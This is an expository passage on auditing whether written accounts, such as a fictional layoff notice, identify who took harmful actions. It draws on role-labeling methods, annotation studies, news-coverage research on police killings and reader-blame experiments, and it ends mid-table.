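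Nouns are harder to label than verbs because their grammar gives fewer clues. "The approval of the board" and "the closure of the depot" have the same form, but the board is the agent and the depot is the patient. Some phrases are ambiguous even to people. "The dismissal of the manager" could describe a manager who lost her job or, less naturally, one who dismissed somebody else. The labeler also has to decide which nouns describe actions. "Management" may refer to the work of managing or to the people who do it, and only the people could be responsible.

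In QANom, a dataset of action nouns, annotators instead write plain questions about each noun, such as "who approved something?", and mark the answer in the sentence. A manager or a union representative who has never heard of ARG0 can check whether "the board" is a good answer to that question, so the auditor can ask the people affected to review the software's output.

Neither approach finds an agent for "decision" in the Norvale draft, because the draft does not attach one to it. Linguists call a participant that a clause leaves out but the context may supply an implicit argument. Sometimes the context supplies it clearly:

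> Maria Keller signed the order on 3 March. The closure took effect two months later.

Most readers will infer that Keller closed the depot. A labeler that works one sentence at a time will find no agent for "closure". Coreference resolution won't help, because it groups expressions that are in the text, and the second sentence has no expression that refers to Keller. Identifying her as the agent requires software that searches earlier sentences for someone who could fill that role.

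Such software can also name the wrong party. If it searches the Norvale draft for whoever made "the difficult decision", the only plausible candidate is the board. Agent recall stays at 25%, but the misattribution rate rises from zero to 25%, because the answer for Keller's order changes from missing to wrong. Mauner and colleagues argued that the unnamed agent of a passive does not by itself refer back to anyone, so the software is inferring something the grammar does not support. An auditor should report two scores, one that counts only agents the draft attaches to the action and one that includes agents inferred from elsewhere. A large difference between them means that much of the attribution has to be guessed.

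Research on responsibility can use FrameNet, a dictionary of situations and the words that evoke them, to check whether an account describes the same situation as the record. The verb "kill" evokes a situation with a killer and a victim, whereas "die" evokes one whose main participant is the person who dies. PropBank's numbered roles show this contrast less directly, because a parser can correctly mark the victim as ARG1 of both verbs. "Human resources dismissed 212 workers" evokes a situation with an employer and employees, but "212 roles were eliminated" evokes the removal of things, in which nobody loses a job. If an auditor adds the missing agent, the second sentence becomes "human resources eliminated 212 roles", which identifies the department but still doesn't describe anyone being dismissed.

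### Television news about police killings

Moreno-Medina and colleagues ran this kind of pipeline on human-written American television news from 2013 to 2019. They started with two databases, one of police killings and one of gun violence. These serve as the source record because they show who died and whether a police officer killed them.

They then searched the closed captions of news broadcasts for coverage of those deaths. Searching for "shot" also returns basketball stories, so they trained a classifier on nearly 200,000 short *Huffington Post* stories, 3,405 of which carried a crime label. They kept captions with at least a 30% estimated probability of being about crime, which reduced about 1.84 million candidate stories to about 713,000. A story also had to mention the victim's name or the street where the death happened, and to air within seven days of the death. Coverage of a civilian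 killing also had to name a suspect. The final sample has 192,944 stories and 466,636 sentences about 5,759 police killings and 7,943 civilian killings.

Next, the researchers replaced every reference to the victim with "Pete" and every reference to a civilian suspect with "Adam", because the role labeler was trained on sentences with human names and worked better on them. They kept sentences in which the victim was the patient of a verb on one of two lists. The transitive list covers forms of "kill", "shoot", "gun", "murder", "hit", "fire", "open (fire)" and "strike". The intransitive list consists of "die" and phrases such as "pronounced dead". To identify nominalizations, they matched phrases such as "officer-involved shooting", "gang-related shooting" and "shooting death of" instead of using the role labeler.

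At least one obscuring structure appeared in 36% of sentences about police killings and 29% of sentences about civilian killings. The table below gives the differences adjusted for the victim's age, sex and race, the date, the local media market and the television station.

| Structure | Civilian killings, all sentences | Difference for police killings | Civilian killings, first sentences | Difference for police killings |
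|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any obfuscation | 29.4% | +7.4 points | 28.2% | +12.0 points |
| No explicit agent | 24.8% | +3.4 | 20.7% | +7.1 |
| Passive, with or without agent | 16.9% | +5.1 | 16.6% | +6.5 |
| Passive without the known agent | 15.0% | +1.5 | 14.1% | +2.4 |
| Intransitive | 10.8% | +1.8 | 7.5% | +4.6 |
| Nominalization | 2.8% | +1.2 | 5.3% | +2.2 |

The differences are too large and consistent to be a sampling accident, but the headline figure overstates how often the coverage leaves out the officer. Passives are 5.1 points more common in sentences about police killings, but passives that omit the known agent are only 1.5 points more common, so about 70% of the extra passives mention an officer, as in "a man was killed by a police officer". The 3.4-point difference in sentences with no explicit agent is more relevant to an audit of whether people can find out who acted.

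First sentences give more cause for concern. There the difference in that narrower measure is 7.1 points, on a base of 20.7%, and much of it comes from intransitives. "A man died" is more than half as common again in the opening sentence when a police officer did the killing. Viewers who catch only the start of a story are therefore less likely to hear who killed the man. (Whether such wording changes how much people blame the officer is a question for the same researchers' experiment on readers.)

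The difference also depended on whether the victim was reportedly armed. Obscuring structures were 5.8 points more common than in coverage of civilian killings when the victim had reportedly been armed, and 13.0 points more common when the database showed no weapon or had no information about one. This doesn't show that anyone chose the wording to protect the police, since other features of the two kinds of case could affect how newsrooms describe them.

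Missing agents in news stories may come partly from the police. For six departments, Moreno-Medina and colleagues applied the same measure to official statements about shootings and matched them to 1,366 news stories about 60 deaths. News sentences were more likely to lack an explicit agent when the department's statement about the same death also lacked one. The estimate implies that the share of such sentences would be about 22 percentage points higher in coverage of a statement that never gave an agent than in coverage of one that always did. This is a correlation, and some deaths may be harder for everyone to describe. Still, it is one more reason to audit the source material as well as the draft.

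### Sentences, stories and comparison groups

None of these percentages is the share of stories that conceal who killed someone. The article's introduction describes 35.6% and 28.8% as shares of stories, but its table of descriptive statistics gives matching figures as shares of sentences. In the 1,366 stories matched to police statements, about 37% of sentences had some obscuring structure, but about 61% of stories contained at least one such sentence. A story with such a sentence can still state plainly elsewhere that an officer fired.

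The civilian cases show how much the surrounding text can add. All 58,033 stories about civilian killings named a suspect, but Moreno-Medina and colleagues found a suspect's name in only 1,735 of the sentences they analysed. They explain that broadcasters often name the suspect in a separate sentence, such as "John Doe was identified as the suspect in the case". The pipeline excludes that sentence because it does not describe the killing, but viewers still learn from it who the suspect is. A Norvale notice could similarly end with "Maria Keller, who made these decisions, will answer questions on Friday". A parser that analyses only sentences with a verb of closing or dismissal would miss that sentence, even though it states who made the decisions.

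Agent recall avoids some of this trouble because it counts actions rather than sentences, so three vague sentences about an action don't lower the score if a fourth clearly identifies who acted.

The television study needed a comparison group because it had no standard for how often a news story should name the killer. Crime reporters use passives no matter who did the killing, and the 29% figure for civilian cases roughly indicates how much obscuring language is routine. Without that figure, a critic could have attributed the whole 36% to favourable treatment of the police.

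To form the group, the researchers started with 49,277 gun deaths and removed suicides, accidents, police shootings and cases without a named suspect, which left 19,325. Requiring a known suspect made the choice of language more comparable but also changed the sample. Domestic violence made up 9% of the original gun cases and 21% of the final sample, and coverage of such deaths might focus on the victim for other reasons. Removing those cases barely changed the result, from 7.4 points to 6.9. A few heavily covered deaths did not account for the result either. Police killings averaged 56 stories each and civilian killings 19, but the difference was still 7.3 points when the researchers gave every victim equal weight.

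An auditor can find that a draft omits Keller by checking it against the source record, but needs a comparison group to claim that the model omits people because their actions were harmful. The model might write "the decision was made" about everything, including pay rises. To find out, the auditor could give it records of welcome decisions that identify the responsible parties just as fully, and see whether agent recall is higher.

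Results also depend on which structures the auditor adds together. Moreno-Medina and colleagues repeated the analysis on 49,024 newspaper sentences. In first sentences, the difference between police and civilian killings in "any obfuscation" was 2.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero, but sentences with no explicit agent were 7.0 points more common for police killings. The measures differ because nominalizations appeared in 14.8% of first sentences about civilian killings and were 7.3 points less common in those about police killings. An auditor who used only the broad measure would have concluded that newspapers treat the two kinds of killing alike.

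Even a complete count of agents misses other ways of shifting responsibility. Ziems and Yang (2021) studied how 82,000 news articles on 7,000 police killings described the people involved. Conservative outlets were more likely to mention a victim's criminal record and put more emphasis on victims who were armed or attacking an officer. An article can state who fired and still use such details to suggest that the victim was to blame for his own death. A layoff notice could do the same by naming Keller and then dwelling on the depot's absence rates.

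### How far to trust the labels

A parser study should report how often its labels agree with those of careful human readers. In the appendix to a manuscript version of the television study, Moreno-Medina and colleagues report that a manual check of a subsample found that 99% of the stories above the threshold were about crime. They illustrate coreference resolution with one story, in which the software wrongly grouped the victim's brother, and a "his" referring to the brother, with the victim. But the appendix gives no accuracy figure for the role labels or for the final classification into passives, intransitives and the rest, so it doesn't show how accurately the software analyzed the stories it selected.

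The researchers consider the error about the brother harmless because they use only sentences that describe the victim's killing. That is reasonable for a story with one dead man and one shooter. But a company notice may mention several people who could have made the decision, and software that treated Keller and the chair of the board as the same person would produce wrong answers throughout.

If the errors were equally common in both groups of stories, they would mostly blur the difference between the groups. Errors more common in one group could create a difference or hide one, and the appendix describes rules that may work unevenly. In a civilian case, the agent counts as present only if the software has linked it to the named suspect. If a caption reads "he was shot by a gunman" and coreference resolution fails to connect the gunman with John Doe, the sentence counts as having no agent.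 In a police case, the agent can be any officer or "they". The stricter civilian rule makes civilian coverage look vaguer than it is, which would shrink the measured difference.

Another detail could have the opposite effect. The printed list of words for police agents includes "officer", "deputy", "sheriff", "sergeant", "detective", "they" and "SWAT", or slight variations on these, but not "police" alone. If the researchers applied the list as printed, they would have wrongly counted "he was shot by police" as having no agent. Without a sample of sentences checked by hand, there is no way to know which effect is larger, or whether either matters much.

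The rule for a missing agent also groups passives where the labeler found no agent with passives where it found a different one, so a sentence that omits the officer would get the same label as one that blames a bystander. An audit should separate these cases. The second is probably rare in a study of police killings but may be common in corporate notices, since the Norvale draft already steers readers towards the board.

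A sensible check would be to have people mark the agent in a few hundred randomly chosen sentences from each group, without seeing the software's answer. The auditor should then report error rates separately for each group and for agents in particular. Those rates can later be used to correct the scores.

### Counting by rule

A role labeler needs training data and some computing power, so researchers often use simpler rules. Poudyal searched abstracts about AI in education for candidate passives by looking for a form of "be" followed by a past participle, and found that 780 of 800 passives had no agent. This rule is easy to inspect, but it would count "colleagues were concerned" as a passive and miss "the decision taken by the board", which has no "be".

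Academic writers routinely leave themselves out of phrases like "data were collected", and readers know who collected the data. The high proportion of missing agents therefore does not mean that the abstracts were written to hide anyone. Poudyal had no separate record of who performed each action, and the counts alone do not separate this convention from sentences such as "guidance should be provided", where the missing party matters.

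Poudyal also used a rule that links an actor to a verb from a prepared list if the verb follows in the same sentence with no more than six words between them. This works for "students must carefully verify the output". In the Norvale draft, exactly six words separate "board" from "close" in "the board, the difficult decision was made to close". With "board" on the list of actors and "close" on the list of verbs, the rule would wrongly identify the board as having closed the depot, when the draft doesn't say who did. A verb-only role labeler, though more complex, would not have made this error because it would have left the actor unidentified.

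Poudyal avoids a common mistake by ignoring nouns that merely appear near an actor, since the phrase "AI governance" does not show that AI governs anything. Poudyal acknowledges that the rules miss pronouns and negation, and recommends checking the rules against a dependency parser and having a second person code the same material.

A dependency parser identifies grammatical relations between words, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)* (Ali and Hassan, 2023) used one to extract pairs such as "shooter kills" and "teenage gunman" from 100 human-written news reports about the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. In the Norvale draft, a correct dependency analysis would not make the board the subject of "close". But it would make "health coverage" the subject of "ended", and a tool that treated subjects as agents would wrongly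 identify the coverage as the agent. Role labeling is designed to distinguish agents from grammatical subjects, so an auditor should use it where possible. Parser-based rules are still useful for a quick first look or for finding passages that deserve closer reading.

### How accurate role labelers are

The best published scores are high, though accuracy will probably be somewhat lower on workplace documents. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Also Do Well!*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to label roles in two stages. The model first marked the verbs and other words that describe events, then the participants in each event. At both stages, the researchers gave it descriptions from the benchmark's guidelines, including what ARG0 and ARG1 mean for each event word, and asked it to check and correct its answers.

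They scored it with F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the correct labels that it finds). The trained model scored 89.1 on *Wall Street Journal* text, 85.6 on the larger CoNLL-2012 benchmark, and 81.1 on text of a different kind from its training data. These scores were less than one point higher than those of earlier, smaller kinds of model. When the researchers marked which words described events, one of the earlier models did better than the trained model on both the *Journal* text and CoNLL-2012.

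The lowest of the three scores is probably the best guide to how a labeler would perform on layoff notices and incident reports, because few labelers have been trained on them. On the text that produced that score, recall was 79.0, so the model missed about a fifth of the labels. Such misses are serious in an audit, because if the draft reads "Keller ended the health cover" and the labeler misses Keller, the draft gets the same score as one that never mentioned her. Auditors who don't check for this will blame writers or models for omitting people the labeler missed.

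Supplying the event words raised the labeler's score on unfamiliar text from 81.1 to 86.1. An auditor who has a source record knows which actions to look for, so a person or a separate program could mark the words for those actions in each draft before the labeler runs.

Without training, the same model scored between 2 and 7 on the three tests, even though Li and colleagues gave it the same descriptions and the same chance to correct itself. The scoring is strict, since on CoNLL-2012 a label counts only if the event word, the exact boundaries of the phrase and the role all match. But their comparison table includes a 2023 system that showed ChatGPT similar examples with the labels filled in, and it scored 84.8 on the *Journal* text when the event words were supplied. The very low scores therefore apply to a small model without training, and would be a poor guide to how the much larger models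 of 2026 perform.

These benchmarks cover every role of every event, including times, places and manner. An audit needs only the agents of a few harmful actions, which may be easier or harder to label than the average role. It also depends on the other steps of the pipeline. If finding the passage, resolving coreference and labeling roles each succeeded nine times in ten, and the errors were independent, all three would succeed only 73% of the time. Matching the agent to the record would lower that further. For example, one annotation format puts the ARG0 label for a long passive on the word "by", so a program that compares only the labeled word with the record will fail to match the agent.

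Identifying who blames whom in news articles is closer to an audit, and it can depend heavily on context. Liang, Nicol and Zhang (2019), in *Who Blames Whom in a Crisis?*, tried this on 998 newspaper articles about the American financial crisis. They gave the software the parties of interest, about three per article, and had it classify whether one party in each pair blamed the other. Their best model reached an F1 of 70, while two human annotators averaged about 94 on a sample of 100 articles. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the gap is out of date, but some of the difficulties remain. One sentence in the articles lists lenders who made lenient loans, home buyers who sought them and Wall Street firms that turned them into securities. A role labeler should handle every clause, since each names its agent, but only someone who knows about the crisis would recognize the sentence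 as blame.

Liang and colleagues also built a version of their model that predicted blame from the parties' names alone, without the article's text. It learned which parties tended to blame which others. Such knowledge can improve a score when the same parties appear again, but it can mislead an auditor. A model that has learned that executives close depots could correctly answer "the chief operating officer" for the Norvale draft, even though nothing in the draft points to her. The auditor would then credit the draft with information that came from the model.

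Language models used as role labelers are particularly prone to this, because they can generate an agent that the sentence doesn't contain. Li and colleagues list invented output among the main obstacles to using them for the task. Their format offers a partial safeguard, since the model has to reproduce the sentence with tags around each participant. The auditor can delete the tags and check by program that the original sentence remains. This check will catch "Keller" if the model adds her to a sentence that never mentioned her, but it won't catch a model that wrongly tags the board as the maker of the decision, because the board is in the sentence.

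## Tests with annotators, human and machine

A parser finds no agent for "the difficult decision was made", but a person reading the Norvale notice might still work out who made it, or wrongly believe they had. An annotator test measures how often each happens. The annotator reads the draft without the source record and answers "who did this?" for each harmful action. A second person, who has the record, then checks the answers.

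### What the annotator does

For each action, the annotator writes down who did it, marks the words in the draft that support the answer and states the identification level. "Cannot tell" is always an acceptable answer. For the Norvale draft, an attentive annotator might hand in this (invented) sheet:

| Question | Answer | Supporting words | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided to close the depot? | The board | "with the approval of the board" | Office or body |
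| Who approved the decision? | The board | "with the approval of the board" | Office or body |
| Who eliminated the 212 roles? | Cannot tell | None | Not at all |
| Who, if anyone, ended the health coverage? | Cannot tell | None | Not at all |

The second person marks the first answer wrong, the next one right and the other two blank, so agent recall and the misattribution rate are both 25%. The marked words also show that the annotator mistook the board's approval for its decision.

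They also expose lucky guesses, such as "the chief operating officer" for the first question, which is right but has no support in the draft. The second person should count such an answer as a blank and tally guesses separately.

Annotators must not see the record before reading the draft. Anyone who has read that Keller ordered the closure will think of her on reaching "the difficult decision was made", and can no longer report how a newcomer would understand it. For the same reason, each annotator should read only one draft per record. If a company tests a vague notice and a clear rewrite on the same people, those who start with the rewrite will already know about Keller when they read the vague one.

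The questions can also reveal what is in the record. "Who dismissed the 212 workers?" implies that somebody dismissed workers, when the draft reports only that roles were eliminated. "Who ended the health coverage?" rules out the possibility that the policy ran out. In *Asking It All*, Pyatkin, Roit and colleagues (2021) built software that writes a question for every possible participant in an event, and they had people rate whether each question made sense in its passage. "Who will bring the plane back to base?" makes sense only if somebody is going to bring a plane back. An auditor can avoid most such leaks by using the draft's own words and adding "if anyone" where the draft doesn't imply an agent. Actions that the draft omits are harder to handle, because any question about them reveals them, so it is best to have annotators first list, in their own words, what happened and who did it.

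### Why people guess

Annotators who are offered a "cannot tell" option do not always use it. When Pyatkin and colleagues tested their questions on human-written text, crowd workers could mark a question as unanswerable. When the participant had no direct grammatical link to the verb or noun in question, the workers still answered half the time, and a manual check found only 36% of those answers plausible. Two smaller datasets record which participants are missing from the passage. For those participants, the workers' responses matched the record in only 57% of cases in one dataset and 39% in the other.

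The software caused some of this by sometimes putting the wrong participant into a question, and the questions covered every role, including places and recipients. Even so, workers the researchers had selected as trustworthy often answered when they shouldn't have. Practice rounds for an audit should include plenty of items whose correct answer is "cannot tell".

The guesses will also follow a pattern. For *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"* (2023), 19 fluent English speakers rated how likely various nouns were to be the agent of an event, without seeing any sentence. The researchers split the raters into two groups seven times, and the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.968. Two single raters would have matched less closely, because averages over nine or ten people hide a good deal of individual disagreement. Still, people evidently share strong expectations about who does things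 and who has things done to them. If ten annotators all answer "management" for the depot closure, they may all be relying on the same expectation rather than on the text.

One way to measure how much the draft contributes is to ask a separate group the same questions without showing them the draft. They might be told that a logistics company closed a depot and asked who decided. If 30% of this group and 35% of those who read the draft answer "the chief operating officer", the draft has contributed very little.

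### Questions in place of role labels

The nearest established method is question-answer driven semantic role labeling, or QA-SRL. Annotators record who did what to whom by writing and answering ordinary questions instead of labeling agents and patients, so they don't have to learn the 89-page PropBank guide. In *Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing* (FitzGerald, Michael and colleagues, 2018), a crowd worker saw a sentence with one verb marked, filled in a seven-slot template to write questions such as "Who blamed someone?", and highlighted the answers. Two other workers then independently answered each question or marked it invalid. In nine days the project collected more than 265,000 valid questions about 64,018 sentences from Wikipedia, news and science textbooks.

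The method's weakness was coverage. On a sample of 100 verbs, it found only about 72% of the participants in a pooled set of annotations that the researchers had cleaned by hand. If an annotator overlooks an agent during an audit, the draft looks vaguer than it is.

Roit, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation*, largely fixed this by training 30 people for about two hours each and keeping the best 11. Two workers annotated each verb separately, and a third reviewed and merged their answers. The merged answers included 95.5% of the participants in an expert standard for another 100 verbs, compared with 70.5% for the 2018 data. The researchers measured agreement with F1, treating one set of answers as the standard for the other. Agreement was 79.8 between individual workers and 84.1 between merged answers from separate teams of three.

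People find action nouns harder to annotate than verbs. *QANom* (Klein, Mamou and colleagues, 2020) used the same procedure with seven trained workers, who first had to decide whether a noun described an action, as "organization" does in "the organization of conferences" but not in "health care organization". Agreement on the participants was 67.2 between individuals and 77.1 after merging. One likely reason for the difficulty is that 43% of the participants in action nouns had no close grammatical connection to the noun, compared with 29% for verbs, so annotators had to infer more of them.

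Annotators can infer too much. One sentence in the dataset reports that a fall in the British pound has led to an increase in exports. Asked "Who exports?", the annotators answered "British", though the sentence uses that word only to describe the currency. Their inference is sensible and probably true, but a reader of the Norvale notice identifies the board by the same kind of inference. When Klein and colleagues examined 32 genuine errors in a comparison with NomBank, they attributed 37% of them to far-fetched interpretation.

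QA-SRL cannot serve as an audit without changes, because its workers write only questions that the sentence answers. For "212 roles were eliminated", a worker would ask what was eliminated, and the data would not show that the agent was missing. An auditor has to ask about the agent whether or not the sentence names one, and let annotators search the whole draft for it. *QAPyramid* (2024) applies QA-SRL to judging what content a summary keeps, which is close to comparing a draft with a record. *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (2026) extends QA-SRL beyond English, starting from a parser that handles verbs and action nouns together.

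### A small agreement calculation

Two annotators who agree may do so partly by chance, particularly if one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from chance alone. Suppose that two people have labeled the Norvale draft as follows:

| Action | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Order to close the depot | The board | Cannot tell |
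| Approval of the order | The board | The board |
| Dismissals | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| End of health cover | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

They agree on three actions out of four, so the observed agreement is 0.75. For chance agreement, take how often each person used each label. A answered "the board" half the time and B a quarter of the time, so both would choose it by chance with probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. For "cannot tell" the figure is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Together they make 0.5, and

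> kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

With so few actions, a single answer can change kappa greatly. It would be 1 if B had also answered "the board" for the order, and 0 if B had overlooked the board's approval. Auditors should therefore pool the answers from dozens of drafts before calculating kappa.

The correction can make a large difference. In the study by FitzGerald and colleagues, workers agreed 90.9% of the time on whether a question was valid, but kappa was only 0.51. They had marked nearly 90% of questions valid, so random labels in the same proportions would have agreed about 81% of the time. In a later round, the researchers encouraged the workers to be more critical. Raw agreement fell to 83.7%, but kappa rose slightly, to 0.55, because the workers used the two labels more evenly and were less likely to agree by chance. An audit of very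 vague drafts will have the same problem, because most of the labels will be "cannot tell".

Kappa in this form suits two annotators and unordered labels. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, is the better choice for identification levels because it works with more annotators and missing answers, and can treat "named person" and "office or body" as closer together than "named person" and "not at all".

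Annotators can agree closely and still be wrong. If A and B had both named the board for the closure order, they would have agreed perfectly, and only comparing their answers with the record would have shown that both were wrong.

### When the draft is ambiguous

Annotators A and B disagree about who decided to close the depot, though both read the account carefully. The sentence "With the approval of the board, the difficult decision was made" can mean that the board made the decision or that it approved someone else's. If an auditor has a third person choose between the two answers, the result will hide the fact that some readers think the board decided and others can't identify who did.

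Roit and colleagues did use a third person, but for a different problem. Their workers often missed participants that were in the sentence, so the reviewer's main task was to combine what each had found. Klein and colleagues suggest that merging raises agreement to the extent that disagreements come from oversights rather than real controversy. To help tell these apart in an audit, the auditor can show each annotator the words the other marked. If B replies "I missed that", it was an oversight. If B replies "I saw that, but it only means they approved it", the text is ambiguous, and the auditor should report both answers with the number of people who gave each.

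A rule in the guidelines can also hide ambiguity. *Great Service! Fine-grained Parsing of Implicit Arguments* (2021) considers the sentence "The experience with every department has been great", which does not specify whose experience it was. Its rule is to record the missing participant as people in general unless it is evidently the speaker or the person addressed. This gives someone training a parser the consistent labels they need. A similar rule for Norvale, such as "never treat approval as a decision", would bring A and B into agreement. But people who receive the notice at home will not have read the guidelines, so the agreement would be little evidence of how they understand it.

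### Annotators who dispute the categories

Annotators sometimes disagree with the question they are asked. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) worked with 79 people from 35 countries, including journalists, activists and researchers, to annotate human-written news about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The team drafted a list of good and bad reporting practices and invited participants to change it.

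Participants added, among other things, the use of the passive to excuse the perpetrator, which is common in Spanish-language coverage. They were objecting to the excuse, which they kept encountering in passive sentences, so their addition doesn't conflict with the advice never to ask annotators to mark passives. An audit can respect the objection by asking who the perpetrator was and, as a separate question, whether the wording excuses them.

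The second question matters even when an account clearly identifies the killer. One group discussed a Cuban article in which a woman's former husband "inflicted several machete blows on her". A participant had labeled the phrase sensationalism. Another argued that naming the machete in a story about a poor settlement also marks the whole community as violent, and the first participant concluded that the definition of "othering" should cover this. A group of Mexican participants read an article that repeatedly mentioned the victim's work as an escort, while calling the man first a "client" and then a "banker". One participant complained that reports of such killings in Mexico contain almost no information about the perpetrator, and another proposed adding a label for how a report describes him, including his occupation.

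In the European group, two participants thought a trial report gave far too much detail about the killing. One of them, a researcher, still valued the passages on how the man had followed and threatened the victim, because they showed a pattern of control. The facilitator suggested that the group needed one label for sensational information and another for too much of it. If the researchers had only calculated kappa on their first list, all of these disagreements would have looked like noise.

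Participants could not agree on a single list for everyone. The English example "passionate outburst" was translated as *crimen pasional*, a phrase that has long been used to excuse such killings. Participants also disagreed over whether reports should give the exact location of a crime. The researchers switched to separate workshops in Spanish and English and aimed for a "tactical consensus", their term for a working agreement that people negotiate for a particular setting and purpose. The Spanish speakers, most of whom were from Latin America, reached one more easily than the English-language group, whose members lived as far apart as Nepal and Kenya.

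Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' shared feminist commitments reduced friction. A group convened to examine layoff notices would have less in common. Dismissed workers might insist that the board that approved a closure is as responsible as the executive who ordered it, and managers might not accept that ending health cover is a separate harm. The auditor should invite both sides to debate such questions before anyone reads a draft, then record the definitions and any dissent. The workshops were meant for dialogue, so they can't show how reliably annotators would apply the resulting definitions, but they are good evidence that a few researchers working alone will leave things out. When one facilitator demonstrated the software on an article that the organizers had already annotated, participants pointed out "six other things" that the annotations had missed.

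### Language models as annotators

A language model can cheaply answer "who did this?" for thousands of drafts, but its answers should be checked against people's. A study of news headlines shows how to do this and how the results can be misread.

Ahmed (2026), in *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained*, used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to label 403 measles headlines from seven English-language news outlets. Nearly all the headlines were from the 2026 outbreak in Bangladesh. The model classified each one as amplifying the threat, assigning blame, reassuring readers or being neutral. A headline counted as assigning blame only if it asserted fault, so merely mentioning a vaccine shortage did not qualify.

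Two people independently labeled a sample of 153 headlines, chosen to include extra cases of blame. They disagreed on 67, and Ahmed reports a kappa of 0.48. A third analyst settled the disagreements by applying the written rules. The model reached a kappa of 0.89 and an accuracy of 93% against these final labels. Its kappa was 0.75 on the simpler question of whether the headline was negative.

The model and the third analyst followed the same written rules, so the 0.89 partly measures how consistently they applied them. It does not show that the model reads headlines better than people do. The human figures are also hard to reconcile. The two people disagreed on 67 of the 153 headlines, so they agreed on 56%. If they had used the four labels in the same proportions, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.42. A kappa of 0.48 would require them to have used the labels in very different proportions.

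The more important result for an audit is that the model under-detected blame by about 17%. Ahmed therefore treats the total of 37 blame headlines as a minimum. If the shortfall was the same throughout, the true number would be about 45. A high overall score can hide this problem, because most headlines were not about blame and the model could do well on those. Auditors who use a model should report its errors separately for the drafts that matter most, including those where the responsible party is hard to find.

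A headline can also assign blame without identifying who acted. Of the 37 headlines, 32 blamed failures such as vaccine stockouts and lapsed campaigns, and only five named individual political actors. The invented headline "Stockout blamed for measles deaths" would count as blame under the study's rules, but an annotator asked who let the vaccine run out would have to answer "cannot tell".

A model asked that question may make the opposite error and supply an agent that the text lacks, as a model used as a role labeler may. The auditor can test for this by deleting every mention of the responsible party from drafts that clearly name one, then checking whether the model's answer changes to "cannot tell". A harder test uses drafts that name an unlikely person as responsible. If a draft reads "the payroll clerk ordered the depot closed" and the model answers "senior management", its answer reflects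 who would usually make such a decision rather than what the draft states.

Other precautions follow from the rules for human annotators. The model must start a new session with only the draft, because a model that has just written the notice still has the record in its context. If the company is real, the auditor should replace the names of the company and its executives, in case the model's training data included news reports about the closure.

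When a model judges drafts from several systems, including its own, it may favor prose that resembles what it would have written. Asking "Who ended the health cover?" leaves less room for this bias than asking "How accountable is this notice, from 1 to 10?", because the auditor can check the answer against the record. The auditor can detect favoritism by having people annotate a sample of the same drafts. If the model's agent recall scores are much higher than people's for its own drafts but match theirs for other systems' drafts, its scores for its own drafts are unreliable.

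An auditor can also use a model as a simulated reader, by prompting it to respond as a dismissed warehouse worker and say whom it blames. This is useful for trying out questions before paying anyone to answer them, but it is a much weaker measurement than annotation because the record contains no correct answer for how much blame Keller deserves. The replies can only be checked against what real readers of the same draft say. A hundred replies from one model are also not equivalent to a hundred readers, since the variation among them depends partly on how randomly the auditor has set the model to choose its words. The model may also have been trained on published experiments on the passive voice and blame, and could then reproduce the expected result for the Norvale notice whether or not any worker would react that way.

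## Experiments on how readers assign blame

A reader test needs people, because a model playing a dismissed warehouse worker cannot show whom real workers would blame. The auditor randomly gives each person one of two accounts of the same events. The blame shift is the difference in how much blame the two groups assign to a party. If readers of the Norvale notice rate Keller's blame at 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and readers of a version that names her rate it at 5, the notice has a blame shift of −3 for Keller.

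Psychologists and economists have tested how readers assign blame in accounts of police shootings, accidents and a famous television mishap. People wrote all the texts, usually the researchers themselves. The results show how readers respond to particular wordings, but not how often language models produce those wordings or whether readers judge an account differently when they know a model wrote it.

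### Identifying, causing and blaming

Readers make at least three judgments about a harmful action, and the source record settles some of them better than others.

| Judgment | Question about Norvale | What the source record settles |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the agent | Who ended the workers' health cover? | Keller did |
| Judging causation | Did the cover end because of her, or would it have run out anyway? | She ended it, though the record may not show what would have happened otherwise |
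| Assigning blame | How much is she to blame? | Only the facts, which readers then weigh by their own values |

A reader can know who made a decision without believing that she caused the harm or blaming her for it. A worker might know that Keller ended the cover and not blame her, because the insurer had just doubled its price. Another might know that she closed the depot but think that falling orders would have closed it within a year. If an experiment measures only blame, and blame falls, the auditor can't tell whether readers failed to notice who acted, doubted that she caused the harm, or understood both and judged her more gently.

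### Four accounts of one police shooting

In March 2022, Moreno-Medina and colleagues recruited 2,402 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read a short news story, adapted from a real case, about an officer who answered a report of domestic violence and killed a 52-year-old man. Only two sentences changed with the wording:

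| Version | Opening | Later sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Active | "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man" | "The police officer shot the man" |
| Passive | "A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer" | "The man was shot by police officers" |
| Agentless | "A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting" | "The man was shot in an officer-involved shooting" |
| Intransitive | "A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting" | "The man got wounded in an officer-involved shooting" |

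Half of the stories added that the man "was reportedly armed", which made eight versions with about 300 readers each. *Media coverage of police* (Ba, 2022) publicly registered all eight versions and the main questions as the study began, so the researchers could not choose their outcomes after seeing the answers. Participants answered yes or no to whether the officer was morally responsible for the death. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the officer should face penalties from the police department and from the law.

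In the published article, Moreno-Medina and colleagues pool the agentless and intransitive versions. Readers of those two versions were 9 percentage points less likely than readers of the active one to hold the officer morally responsible. The online appendix reports the two versions separately. The first row of the table below shows the results for the active version, and the other rows show differences from it. Asterisks mark differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

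| Version | Officer morally responsible | Support for department penalties | Support for legal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 72% | 3.93 | 3.73 |
| Passive | −2 points | 0.00 | +0.03 |
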